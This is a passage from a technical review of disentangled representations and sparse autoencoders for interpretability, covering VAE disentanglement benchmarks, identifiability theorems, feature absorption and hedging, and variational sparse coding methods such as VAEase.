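Locatello and colleagues trained over 12,000 models to see how much the choice of loss matters. They ran six methods on seven image datasets, with six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting. Every model had the same convolutional architecture and ten latents. The 2020 version of the paper added an eighth dataset, which brought the total to more than 14,000 models.

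On average, the choice of loss explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Adding the penalty strength raised this to 59%, and the researchers attributed the rest to the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. The effect of the loss varied widely between datasets. For MIG, it explained 72% of the variance on SmallNORB, which contains photographs of toys, but only 10% on a version of dSprites with noisy backgrounds.

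This partly explains why Chen and colleagues found a strong link between low total correlation and high MIG. They averaged each setting over 40 random starts, and averages can follow a clear trend even when single runs vary widely. Someone with one trained model and no labels cannot use that trend to tell whether the run went well.

Locatello and colleagues looked for ways to choose good models without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL term, the full VAE loss and total correlation had no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. They also tried picking the best setting on a dataset with known factors and using it elsewhere. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the score also changed.

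The study also tested the belief that disentangled codes make later learning easier. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the true factors from the codes, using between 10 and 10,000 labelled examples. They divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000, so a high ratio meant that a classifier did almost as well with few labels as with many. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. Classifiers trained on their codes were more accurate on the dSprites datasets and to some degree on Shapes3D, but some scores may partly measure how much information a code contains rather than how the code arranges it.

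This is weaker evidence against disentanglement than it first appears, because few of the models were well disentangled and a code that gives poor accuracy can still have a high ratio. Locatello and colleagues also cite work in which some forms of disentanglement helped with abstract visual reasoning and with limiting the influence of sensitive attributes on predictions. Those tasks depend more directly on keeping factors separate.

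The comparison of losses has limits. The datasets were mostly synthetic, with independent and evenly distributed factors, and the researchers varied only one setting per method. They also used batches of 64 inputs for all methods, whereas the original work on β-TCVAE used 2,048.

### Weak supervision and later work

The theorem applies to methods trained only on separate, unlabelled inputs. Information about how inputs are related can remove the ambiguity. Suppose two pictures show the same colour at different positions, with codes (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5). Only the first latent changes. After the 45-degree rotation, the codes are (1.06, 0.35) and (−0.35, −1.06), so both latents change. If training requires some latent to be equal in both pictures, the original axes meet the requirement and the rotated ones don't, even though no one has labelled the colour or the position.

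This is weak supervision. Bouchacourt and colleagues used groups of inputs that share a factor, and other researchers used small numbers of labels. Consecutive video frames provide similar information without extra labelling. *A Sober Look* recommends such settings over purely unsupervised ones, and cites results in non-linear ICA that show when such extra information identifies the factors. The rule needs pairs in which the factors vary separately, so it could not separate colour from position if the two always changed together.

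*Disentangling Granularity* (Chen, Xiang and Wang, 2025) cites evidence that VAEs succeed on the standard datasets because the true factors happen to lie close to the data's non-linear principal components. Small changes to local correlations in the images make VAEs less successful. This agrees with the account of Rolínek and colleagues, and it makes the benchmark scores a poor guide to how VAEs will perform on other data.

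Their own proposal, β-STCVAE, relaxes the independence requirement by dividing the latents into groups of equal size and penalising dependence only between groups. With 12 latents, the groups can have 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6 members, and groups of one give β-TCVAE. In more than 100,000 training runs, a suitable group size usually gave a better VAE loss than β-TCVAE, except in some settings on dSprites. They conclude that requiring every latent to be independent favours simple factors over complex ones that need several latents. However, the penalty does not favour any particular axes within a group, and the group size is another setting to choose.

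### Fewer factors or more features than dimensions

Templeton and colleagues treat dictionary learning, the family that includes SAEs, as part of the wider literature on disentanglement. SAEs are designed for data with more features than dimensions, whereas disentangling methods are generally designed for data with no more factors than dimensions. The VAEs in the Locatello study, for example, described images of 64 × 64 pixels with ten latents.

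The two approaches also differ in how often their factors apply. Every dSprites image has a position and a size, so the latents for these should have a meaningful value on every input. Arabic script is absent from almost all tokens, so a latent for it should usually be zero.

A Gaussian prior handles this second case badly. With the three colour directions in a plane, the point (1, 0), which is pure red, has the sparse code (1, 0, 0). But of all the codes that reproduce the point exactly, the most probable under a standard Gaussian is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which uses all three latents. Some VAEs avoid this by replacing the Gaussian prior with a sparse one.

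Scores such as MIG and DCI do not carry over directly either, because they need a complete list of the true factors. For dSprites the list is short and known in advance, but Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contains, and thought it quite likely that their dictionaries were orders of magnitude too small to include them all.

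## When sparse training recovers the true features

Independence alone does not identify the true factors, but an SAE's linear decoder and sparse latents rule out most of the alternatives. Recovering the true features then depends on whether the data determine the dictionary, whether the loss is lowest at that dictionary, and whether training reaches it.

### When the data determine the dictionary

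With a linear decoder, independence can be enough to fix the axes, as long as the latents are not Gaussian. Suppose a and b are independent, and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. If a and b are equal, u is ±√2 and v is 0. If they differ, u is 0 and v is ±√2. So u and v are uncorrelated but not independent, because one is zero exactly when the other is not. Linear ICA therefore looks for the axes along which the latents are most nearly independent. Comon proved in 1994 that this identifies the original latents, up to order and scale, if at most one is Gaussian.

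Standard ICA needs at least as many input dimensions as latents, because it recovers the latents with a linear map. When there are more latents than dimensions, sparsity can do the work instead. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the data determine a dictionary D with m columns under three conditions:

- Every input equals Dz exactly, for a code z with at most k non-zero latents.
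- No two different codes of this kind give the same input.
- The data include enough varied inputs from every possible set of k latents.

Any other dictionary with m columns that reconstructs every input from at most k latents must then have the same columns, apart from their order and scale.

The reason is easiest to see for k = 1, where the inputs lie on m different lines through the origin. Each column can account for only one line, so a second dictionary with m columns needs one column along each line to fit the same inputs. For k = 2, the inputs fill a plane for each pair of columns. The plane of columns 1 and 2 meets the plane of columns 1 and 3 along column 1, so the planes determine the columns.

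If the latents' values are random, k + 1 inputs from each set of k latents are enough. With 10 latents and k = 2, there are 45 sets, so 135 inputs suffice. With 32,768 latents and k = 32, there are about 10¹⁰⁹ sets, far more than any dataset could cover. Hillar and Sommer note that sparse coding seems to need much less data in experiments, but they have no theorem for that case. A larger dataset also does not help if some combinations never occur. For example, any text that contains the word "short" also contains a word that starts with S.

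In one experiment, researchers compressed patches of natural images with a random matrix and then learned a sparse code for the result. The dictionary's columns looked like noise, but correlating the latents with the original patches recovered the familiar Gabor patterns, so the codes were right. A column's appearance is therefore a poor test of whether a method has found the right one.

All of this assumes that the features combine linearly. Klindt and colleagues cite a theorem that gives this some support. Under certain conditions, a classifier trained to the lowest possible loss represents the variables behind its data up to a linear map. But the theorem assumes as many dimensions as variables, which excludes superposition.

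Hillar and Sommer leave open whether training finds the dictionary, since the loss is not convex. Klindt and colleagues suggest the weak encoders of SAEs may be one reason different training runs do not always find the same features, despite the uniqueness theorems.

### Recovery when features are extremely rare

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked which dictionary minimises an SAE's reconstruction error. Their simplified SAE used the same matrix for the encoder and decoder, and had a ReLU but no biases or sparsity penalty.

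One of their examples has three features in a plane, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). An SAE with these columns reconstructs every input perfectly, so no dictionary has a lower loss. But if the features are present in amounts 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the second and third nearly cancel, and the input is (0.5, 0.2). The code is then (0.5, 0.2, 0), so the strongest feature has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.2 and the next strongest from 0.8 to 0. The dictionary is right, but both sets of amounts give the same input, and the encoder returns the sparser one. This, rather than a penalty, causes the shrinkage.

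The problem disappears when features are so rare that almost no input contains more than one. If no two feature directions have a positive inner product, then when one feature is active, every other latent is zero or less before the ReLU. The ReLU sets those latents to zero, so the code is exact. Cui and colleagues prove that the true directions minimise the loss in this limit, and state that these directions are the only solution when the SAE has as many latents as there are features.

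The uniqueness claim has exceptions. Suppose the four features in a plane are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Four latents with these directions rotated by 45 degrees also reconstruct every input perfectly. For the input (1, 0), two of them are active at 0.71 each, and their contributions add up to (1, 0). An L1 penalty would distinguish the two dictionaries, but the theorem's loss doesn't include one. The condition on inner products is also restrictive, because at most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy it, and SAEs often have many times more latents than that.

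For features that are not extremely rare, Cui and colleagues propose a change to the loss. If e is the difference between the true code and the SAE's code, the reconstruction error is ‖De‖², which can be much smaller than the error in the code, ‖e‖². In the example with three features, e is (0, 0.8, 0.8), so ‖e‖² is 1.28, but De is zero. Their weighted SAE weights the error in each input dimension, giving less weight to dimensions that mix several features. Since the features are unknown, Cui and colleagues use a dimension's variance to estimate how mixed it is, and give dimensions with high variance more weight.

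Weights cannot help in that example because the reconstruction is already perfect. They matter only when the SAE must trade errors in some dimensions against errors in others. In a synthetic test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the weighted SAE estimated the true amounts better than a standard one when the features were common, with a similar reconstruction error. On Pythia-160M, with TopK and k = 32, weighting raised the average score for automatic explanations from 76.1% to 79.8%, and the score rose in all 12 layers. These scores are only indirect evidence that the latents are closer to the model's own features.

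### Bias adaptation

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give conditions for identifying the features and an algorithm that provably finds them. Their conditions do not require inputs from every set of latents:

- Each input contains at most a small, fixed number of features.
- When a feature is present, its average strength is not close to zero.
- For every pair of features, the share of one feature's inputs that also contain the other is far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.
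- The feature directions are nearly perpendicular.

The data then approximately determine a smallest dictionary. Any other dictionary that meets the conditions has the same directions, or splits some of them into several directions that add up to the original. Unlike Hillar and Sommer's theorem, this result does not require knowing the number of features.

With 10,000 features, the limit on co-occurrence requires that far fewer than 1% of the inputs containing one feature also contain any other given feature. "Short" and "starts with S" violate this limit because every input with the first also contains the second.

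The training method, bias adaptation, controls how often each latent fires by changing its bias. An ordinary optimiser trains the other parameters to reduce the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty. Every 50 steps, the algorithm checks how often each latent has fired and adjusts its bias:

- If the latent fired more often than its target rate, its bias falls by a small fraction of the largest value it reached before the activation function.
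- If it fired on fewer than one input in a million, its bias rises by a small fraction of the average of those largest values over its group.

The bias stays the same between these two limits, so the target is a maximum, whereas Ng's KL penalty also pushes latents up towards their target. Some features are much more common than others, so the full method, group bias adaptation, divides the latents into ten groups with targets from 10% down to 0.1%.

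The proof of recovery covers a simpler version with one group, a fixed bias and random feature directions. It also makes the SAE's output negligibly small, so that each latent learns independently of the others. Under these conditions, at least one latent aligns almost perfectly with each feature after a constant number of steps. But with three equally strong features per input, the theorem needs at least about n^2.5 latents for n features, or about a million for 256 features. In simulations where the latents did interact, 2,048 were enough for 256 features in 48 dimensions. Interaction has a benefit that the theorem does not capture, because a feature that one latent has learned disappears from the remaining error, and other latents are then less likely to learn it too.

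The simulations support the limit on co-occurrence. With 256 features, 1/√n is about 6%, and the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that level.

Chen and colleagues also tested the full method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba, using 66,000 latents and 100 million tokens. At the same sparsity, its reconstruction error was about equal to TopK's and clearly lower than L1's. The results changed little with the number of groups or the lowest target, as long as there were at least ten groups and the highest target was between 10% and 50%. The method's latents also agreed more across random seeds than TopK's did, though L1's agreed more still in three of four comparisons. Qwen's true features are unknown, so these results do not show that the method recovered them.

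### Absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when one feature always comes with another. Let f₁ stand for "starts with S" and f₂ for the word "short", and let their directions be perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose 20% of inputs contain f₁ alone, 5% contain both, and the rest contain neither.

With one latent for each feature, the average number of active latents is 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30. The SAE can lower this by making two changes:

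- The first latent keeps the column f₁, but its encoder row becomes f₁ − f₂. On inputs with both features, it receives 1 − 1 = 0 and stays silent.
- The second latent keeps the encoder row f₂, but its column becomes f₁ + f₂, so it supplies both features at once.

Every reconstruction is still perfect, and the average L1 norm falls from 0.30 to 0.25. If all columns must have unit length, the second latent must be 1.41 instead of 1, but the average still falls to 0.27. The first latent now appears to mean "starts with S", except that it never fires on "short", because the more specific second latent has absorbed the general feature.

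The absorbed dictionary is the one that Hillar and Sommer's theorem identifies. The inputs in this example lie on only two lines, along f₁ and f₁ + f₂, so with k = 1 those are the unique columns. Better optimisation would not remove absorption, because the absorbed dictionary has a lower loss than the true features.

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When a specific feature could occur only with a more general one, the specific feature's latent absorbed the general feature. Weaker links produced partial absorption. For example, when the specific feature came with the general one 95% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. Partial absorption also occurred when the general feature varied in strength, because a single latent cannot represent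 two amounts that change separately. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, found that absorption is often partial in language models too.

Chanin and colleagues looked for evidence in language models using the first letters of words, because the right answer is known for every token. In one Gemma Scope SAE, latent 6510 fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where latent 1085 fired instead. The column of latent 1085 pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", with a cosine similarity of 0.12, but the latent was so active that it contributed about as much of that direction as latent 6510 usually did. Removing latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". Removing it had no significant effect when they first took the "starts with S" direction out of its column, which shows that the model was using the absorbed part.

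They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases in which the general latent does not activate at all and a single other latent clearly takes its place. Anyone who uses a latent as a detector should expect it to miss some inputs that contain the feature, and these misses do not show up in a list of the inputs that activate it most.

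### Hedging

Wider dictionaries make absorption worse, but an SAE with too few latents for all the features can reduce its error by mixing related features into one latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging.

Suppose an SAE has a single latent, which uses the same unit vector for its encoder and decoder, and that 30% of inputs contain f₁ alone and 10% contain both f₁ and f₂. If the latent points along f₁, it reconstructs the first group perfectly and misses all of f₂ in the second, for an average squared error of 0.10. Turning it to 0.96f₁ + 0.29f₂ lowers the error to 0.07. The inputs have the largest mean square along this new direction, much as in PCA. An L1 penalty with weight 0.1 hardly changes the direction.

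Hedging does not require one feature to imply the other. Suppose the latent has the value 1 whenever f₁ is present, and the decoder also has an offset b. To minimise the squared error, b must include the average amount of f₂ when f₁ is absent, and the latent's column must include the *difference* that the presence of f₁ makes. This accounts for the direction of the mixing in their four experiments:

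| Relation between the features | f₂ when f₁ is present | f₂ when f₁ is absent | Difference | f₂ in the trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | none |
| f₂ occurs only with f₁ | 20% | 0% | +0.2 | positive |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | +0.1 | positive, but none with a strong L1 penalty |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | negative |

The strong penalty helps in the third case because mixing in f₂ makes the latent fire on some inputs that contain only f₂. It does not help in the second or fourth case, where the mixing never makes the latent fire more often. With two latents, the SAE recovered both correlated pairs.

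In language models, the missing features are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging by adding 64 latents to each trained SAE. They then trained the enlarged SAE and an unmodified copy on another 250 million tokens. If an original latent had been hedging, its column in the enlarged SAE should lose part of the new latent's direction. They measured how much of the difference between the original latents' columns in the two versions lay along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the amount expected for random directions.

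On Gemma 2 2B, the effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It shrank as the dictionaries grew, but did not reach zero even with 65,536 latents. A single latent added to another SAE learned to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute used in such links. Hedging should occur with pairs like this, where one feature is general and the other is specific.

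Changing the width therefore reduces either absorption or hedging but worsens the other. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, reduce absorption but are more prone to hedging because their inner levels are narrow.

### Too few or too many active latents

An SAE with the right number of latents can still learn the wrong directions if it activates the wrong number of latents at once. Suppose f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1) each occur in half of the inputs, independently, and a TopK SAE has two latents but k = 1. With the true directions, it loses one feature whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.25. If the second latent's decoder direction changes to (0.53, 0.85), the error falls to 0.095, because that latent now reconstructs f₂ alone fairly well and f₁ + f₂ very well. The features are independent, so this mixing comes only from the limit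 on k.

BatchTopK with the same k would avoid this problem, because the inputs contain one feature on average and BatchTopK can use two latents for some inputs and none for others. A lower average would bring the mixing back.

If k is too large, a wrong dictionary may have the same loss as the true one. Suppose each input contains either f₁ or f₂, but k = 2. The columns (0.96, −0.28) and (−0.28, 0.96) reconstruct f₁ perfectly with the code (1.14, 0.33), and f₂ with the code (0.33, 1.14). Both latents are active on every input, and each column mixes one feature with a negative amount of the other. With k = 1, this dictionary would have a higher error than the true one.

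The first-letter tests on Gemma Scope SAEs are consistent with this. At a low L0, the latent for a letter rarely fired on tokens that didn't start with that letter, but it missed many that did. At a high L0, it missed fewer but fired on more of the wrong tokens. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the results varied between letters. Absorption also causes missed tokens, so the tests do not isolate the effect of L0. In the hedging experiments, a very low L0 increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but much less than a narrow dictionary did.

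Reconstruction error is a poor guide to the right L0, the number of active latents. Researchers usually compare SAEs by their error at a given L0, and in the example with k = 1, that comparison would rank the mixed dictionary above the true one.

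## Adding random sampling to sparse codes

An SAE's encoder returns one code for each input, whereas a VAE's encoder returns a distribution from which codes are sampled during training. Combining sampling with sparsity could remove the need to choose a penalty weight λ, because a VAE can learn how noisy the data are along with its other parameters. Random codes can also smooth away some of the local minima in which an SAE's training gets stuck. However, an ordinary VAE switches latents off for the whole dataset, not for individual inputs.

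### Why a VAE prunes the same latents for every input

Lu and colleagues explain this with a linear decoder. When a VAE doesn't need a latent for some input, the KL term pushes that latent to μ = 0 and σ = 1, so the decoder receives pure noise from it. If the decoder assumes noise of variance s² in the data, the noise in the code adds

Σⱼ σⱼ²‖dⱼ‖² / 2s²

to the loss for each input, where dⱼ is the decoder column of latent j. When s² is small, a latent can have σ = 1 only if its column is close to zero. All inputs share the column, so shrinking it disables the latent everywhere.

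Suppose s² is 0.01, the column has length 1, and the feature is present in amount 1 on 0.5% of inputs. On an input without the feature, σ = 1 would add 50 nats to the loss. Lowering σ to about 0.1 keeps the latent close to zero and adds 2.3 nats instead, but it does so on every input. Deleting the column adds 50 nats only on inputs that have the feature, which averages 0.25 nats per input. The VAE therefore drops the feature, and a shorter column would not change that.

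A non-linear decoder could in principle do better by using a few always-active latents to determine which of the others to ignore on each input. But Lu and colleagues point out that a decoder complex enough to do this could also overfit, since a VAE with enough capacity can reconstruct a finite training set from a single active latent.

### Spike-and-slab codes

Under the spike-and-slab prior, each latent is either exactly zero or drawn from a broad distribution (the slab), so different inputs can have different sets of active latents. *Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding for Unsupervised Feature Discovery* (2012) recommends this prior because it avoids shrinkage by controlling whether a latent is active separately from how large it is. *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* (2012) uses an iterative procedure to approximate the whole distribution of codes for each input,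 rather than finding only the most probable code.

Tonolini, Jensen and Murray-Smith (2019), in *Variational Sparse Coding*, replaced the iterations with a VAE encoder. For each latent, the encoder outputs a probability πⱼ of being active, as well as a mean and a standard deviation for the value if it is active. If the prior has an activation probability of π₀, the KL term is

Σⱼ [πⱼ KL(slabs) + πⱼ ln(πⱼ/π₀) + (1 − πⱼ) ln((1 − πⱼ)/(1 − π₀))]

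where KL(slabs) compares the two Gaussian distributions of active values.

With π₀ = 0.01 and a standard Gaussian slab, a latent that is certainly off adds 0.01 nats to the loss. One that is certainly on, with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, adds 4.6 nats for being active and 2.3 for its value. Keeping the rare feature from the example would now add about 0.05 nats on average, while dropping it would add 0.25.

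The actual prior in *Variational Sparse Coding* is more flexible. Training also learns a small set of artificial inputs, and for each real input x a classifier picks one of them, xᵤ. The encoder's distribution for xᵤ then serves as the prior for x. The loss is

(average of −log p(x | z)) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ q(z | xᵤ)) + m KL(π̄ᵤ ‖ ρ)

where m is the number of latents and π̄ᵤ is the average activation probability for xᵤ. The last term pulls this average towards a target ρ, much like Ng's penalty on activation rates.

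Sampling an on-off choice gives no gradient, so Tonolini and colleagues replaced the step with a steep sigmoid:

zⱼ = sigmoid(c(ηⱼ − 1 + πⱼ)) × (μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ)

Here ηⱼ is uniform between 0 and 1, and c rises from 50 to 200 during training. For example, if πⱼ = 0.1, a draw of ηⱼ = 0.95 should turn the latent on. The sigmoid gives 0.92 at c = 50 and almost exactly 1 at c = 200.

Even with this prior, the model tended to store all the information in a few latents and set the rest to zero for almost all inputs. To prevent this, Tonolini and colleagues began training by drawing every active value from a standard Gaussian, whatever the input. At first, only the pattern of active latents could carry information, so different inputs had to activate different latents. The values gradually became informative as training continued.

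They tested the method on drawings of faces in which a mouth, eyes, a hat and a bow tie each appeared half the time. Eighteen continuous variables controlled the shapes and positions of these parts. The model used 20 of its 60 latents, and most of those 20 correlated with only one part of the face. A β-VAE with 60 latents had no such clear structure. The evidence consists of correlation plots. They show more clearly that the model separated the four parts than that it gave each of the 18 variables its own latent.

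Fallah and Rozell (2022), in *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding*, criticise the sigmoid because such relaxations can give poor gradient estimates. They instead draw each latent from a Laplace distribution. These draws are never sparse on their own, so they apply a soft threshold that sets small values to exactly zero, and they prove that the result has a spike-and-slab distribution. For a Laplace distribution centred at zero with scale 1, a threshold of 2.3 sets 90% of draws to zero, and the nonzero values again follow a Laplace distribution.

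Several quite different codes may also be plausible for the same input. *A Truncated EM Approach for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* (2012) notes that the distribution of codes given an input has a single peak under a Laplace prior but can have several under a spike-and-slab prior. Suppose two columns overlap by 0.9 and the input lies halfway between them, so either latent alone would explain it about equally well. If an encoder gives each latent an independent 50% chance of being active, then half the time it selects both or neither. Tonolini and colleagues' encoder has this limitation because it treats the latents as independent given the input.

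### A narrow Gaussian in place of the spike

Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, avoided on-off choices by giving each latent a mixture of two Gaussians as its prior. With a weight of 80%, the latent comes from a narrow Gaussian with variance 0.05, and otherwise from a standard one. Their loss is

(average of −log p(x | z)) + β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) + α D(q(z), p(z))

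where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset and D measures its distance from the prior. The extra term matters because the ordinary KL term compares the prior with the codes for one input at a time. A sparse prior describes how latents should vary *across* inputs, and no single input's Gaussian distribution can match it.

To measure sparsity they used the Hoyer measure, which for a code y with m latents is

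(√m − ‖y‖₁/‖y‖₂) / (√m − 1)

The Hoyer sparsity measure is 1 for a code with one non-zero latent and 0 if all latents have the same magnitude. With four latents, the code (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59. Mathieu and colleagues first divided each latent by its standard deviation over the dataset, because otherwise a VAE that uses the same few latents for every input would get a high score.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the mixture prior gave much sparser codes than a Gaussian prior, but only with the extra term; sparsity was far lower at α = 0. Trousers, dresses and shirts mostly used different latents, and reconstruction worsened only slightly at large α. The narrow Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.22, so, as Tonolini and colleagues pointed out, the "off" latents are close to zero but not exactly zero.

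The method worked less well on text. In *Learning Sparse Sentence Encoding without Supervision*, Prokhorov, Li and colleagues (2020) tried it on three text collections (reviews, encyclopedia entries and questions) and could not get steady sparsity with any setting of the loss weights. An L1 penalty on the encoder's outputs did not make the codes sparser than an ordinary VAE's.

Their own model again uses the spike-and-slab distribution but also treats each latent's probability of being off as random. This probability has a Beta prior, a distribution over numbers from 0 to 1, and the encoder predicts a Beta distribution for it from each input. Changing the prior's two parameters reliably controlled sparsity. With 768 latents, classifiers trained on these sparse codes were about as accurate as those trained on dense VAE codes. With 32 latents, the sparse codes did slightly worse on the reviews.

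### VAEase

Lu and colleagues kept the Gaussian prior and changed what the decoder receives. Their design, VAEase, uses the fact that σ already indicates whether a latent is in use. It is near 1 for an unused latent and near 0 for one that carries precise information. For each input, VAEase does the following:

1. The encoder computes μⱼ and σⱼ for every latent.
2. Sampling gives zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, as in an ordinary VAE.
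3. The decoder receives (1 − σⱼ)zⱼ in place of zⱼ.

An unused latent therefore reaches the decoder as zero, while a precise one passes through almost unchanged. With a linear decoder, the noise now adds

Σⱼ σⱼ²(1 − σⱼ)²‖dⱼ‖² / 2s²

to the loss, which is zero when σⱼ is either 0 or 1. (Lu and colleagues print the factor as 1 − σⱼ², which is also zero at σⱼ = 1, so their argument still holds.) In the earlier example, the latent adds nothing on inputs without the feature and about 2.8 nats on the 0.5% that have it. The average is 0.014 nats, so keeping the feature is clearly worthwhile.

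Giving σ to the decoder separately would not work, because the encoder could then store the whole input in σ, which has no noise, and the decoder could ignore z.

Lu and colleagues prove two theorems about VAEase. The first concerns data that lie on several manifolds, which are curved surfaces of possibly different dimensions. If the number of latents is at least the sum of the manifolds' dimensions, then as s² approaches zero, the best solution reconstructs the data perfectly, and the number of active latents on almost every input equals the dimension of that input's manifold. An ordinary VAE cannot always achieve this.

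This theorem concerns the number of active latents and does not guarantee that they match the true features. It also requires many latents for data in superposition. If each input contains two of ten features, there are 45 possible planes with a total dimension of 90, so the theorem requires 90 latents even though ten would be enough.

The second theorem, on local minima, applies to one input at a time and assumes that there are as many latents as dimensions and that the decoder's directions are known and perpendicular. Under these assumptions, the VAEase loss has a single minimum, apart from changes of sign, while an SAE loss can have 2^d minima for some inputs. This supports the idea that sampling smooths the loss, but assuming known, perpendicular directions removes most of the difficulty of training an SAE.

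Lu and colleagues compared the methods first on points from three four-dimensional subspaces, then on activations from a Pythia language model. They split the latents into two groups by average activity, choosing the boundary that made the averages within each group as similar as possible, and counted the latents in the higher group as active.

| Method | Active latents in each subspace (true value 4) | Error on Pythia | Active latents on Pythia |
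|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10, 11, 8 | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| Log penalty | 8, 8, 8 | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| TopK | 10, 10, 7 | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 39.5 | 22.5 |

As expected from the argument about fixed sparsity, the VAE used 13 latents for every input, close to the 12 needed for all three subspaces together. TopK used only four latents per input, but these varied between inputs from the same subspace. On Pythia, VAEase had the lowest error and the fewest active latents.

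The Pythia test provides little evidence about superposition, because the autoencoders had 300 latents for activations with 512 dimensions. Lu and colleagues also did not test whether people could interpret the latents, which they considered outside the scope of their work. Their closest test compared the active latents with image labels. On Fashion-MNIST, the sets of active latents differed by 2.1 latents on average between pictures from different classes and by 0.7 within a class. On MNIST, these averages were much closer, at 0.5 between classes and 0.3 within a class.

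### Sampling before a top-k selection

In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) added sampling to TopK SAEs, hoping that noise would favour general features over narrow ones. A latent whose mean varies with variance V across tokens, and whose noise has variance σ², can carry at most about ½ ln(1 + V/σ²) nats of information. With V = 1, this is 2.3 nats at σ = 0.1 but only 0.35 at σ = 1. Noise should therefore erase the fine distinctions between similar latents first.

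The existing code for these variational SAEs fixes σ at 1 and, in that mode, skips the sampling. The KL term is then

½‖μ‖²

which is an L2 penalty on the latents. Baker and Li compared this version with a TopK SAE that had an explicit L2 penalty, training each 13 times. Five implementation details, such as the initial length of the decoder columns, accounted for all the measurable differences. With those details matched, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) differed by only 0.0003, well within the variation between runs.

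An L2 penalty gives no reason to expect more general latents, because duplicating a latent lowers the penalty. If one latent of size 1 represents a feature, the sum of squares is 1. Two latents of size 0.5 with the same decoder direction give the same reconstruction, but their sum of squares is 0.5.

When Baker and Li let the model learn σ and turned sampling on, FVE fell from 0.900 for the ordinary TopK SAE to 0.329, even with a KL weight of only 0.0001. Removing the KL term raised FVE to just 0.351, recovering 3.9% of the drop, so almost all of the drop came from the sampling.

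The variational model added noise before choosing the k largest latents. In an ordinary trained TopK SAE, the median gap between the last latent selected and the first one left out was 0.0001. The smallest σ that the variational model allowed was about 0.05, or 80 to 540 times the typical gaps. When independent noise of that size is added to two latents separated by 0.0001, the smaller one ranks higher 49.9% of the time.

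The changes also affected latents far above the cutoff. In one model with σ around 0.22, two passes over the same token had a Jaccard overlap of 0.109, meaning that 10.9% of the latents selected in either pass were selected in both. The passes shared about 50 of the 256 latents each selected, compared with 32 expected for two random selections. About a quarter of the selected latents had means of zero, so they were selected only because of noise.

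Baker and Li then varied the initial noise, and repeated the experiment with JumpReLU, which uses learned thresholds:

| Initial σ | TopK: FVE | TopK: overlap | JumpReLU: active latents | JumpReLU: FVE | JumpReLU: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no sampling | 0.900 | 1 | 270 | 0.921 | 1 |
| 0.607 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 122 | 0.340 | 0.263 |
| 0.223 | 0.471 | 0.109 | 331 | 0.635 | 0.553 |
| 0.135 | 0.611 | 0.169 | 268 | 0.707 | 0.719 |
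| 0.050 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 270 | 0.785 | 0.709 |

For TopK, FVE and overlap rose together as the noise fell, and BatchTopK behaved similarly. This correlation does not prove that unstable selection caused the poor reconstruction, because the noise also makes the selected values less accurate. The JumpReLU results suggest that both effects matter, since FVE rose from 0.707 to 0.785 as σ fell from 0.135 to 0.050, while the overlap hardly changed. Strong noise also moved JumpReLU's number of active latents far from its target of 256.

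All these results are from a small, one-layer language model, using 2,048 latents and k = 256. Selecting an eighth of the latents is unusual for an SAE, and it puts the cutoff where many latents have similar values. The gaps between values near the cutoff would probably be wider with a smaller k, although noise of 0.05 could still be too large.

### Noise that leaves the selection alone

Like Baker and Li's models, VAEase samples Gaussian codes, but the noise enters at a different point. In VAEase, σ determines which latents reach the decoder, and the encoder computes σ without randomness. Two passes over the same input therefore use the same latents, with slightly different values. Training can also make those values very precise by reducing σ, which could not fall below 0.05 in Baker and Li's models.

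The failure of sampling before TopK is therefore not evidence against VAEase. But neither study tested VAEase with more latents than dimensions, so it is unclear whether its advantage would hold for the dictionaries that researchers use for interpretability.

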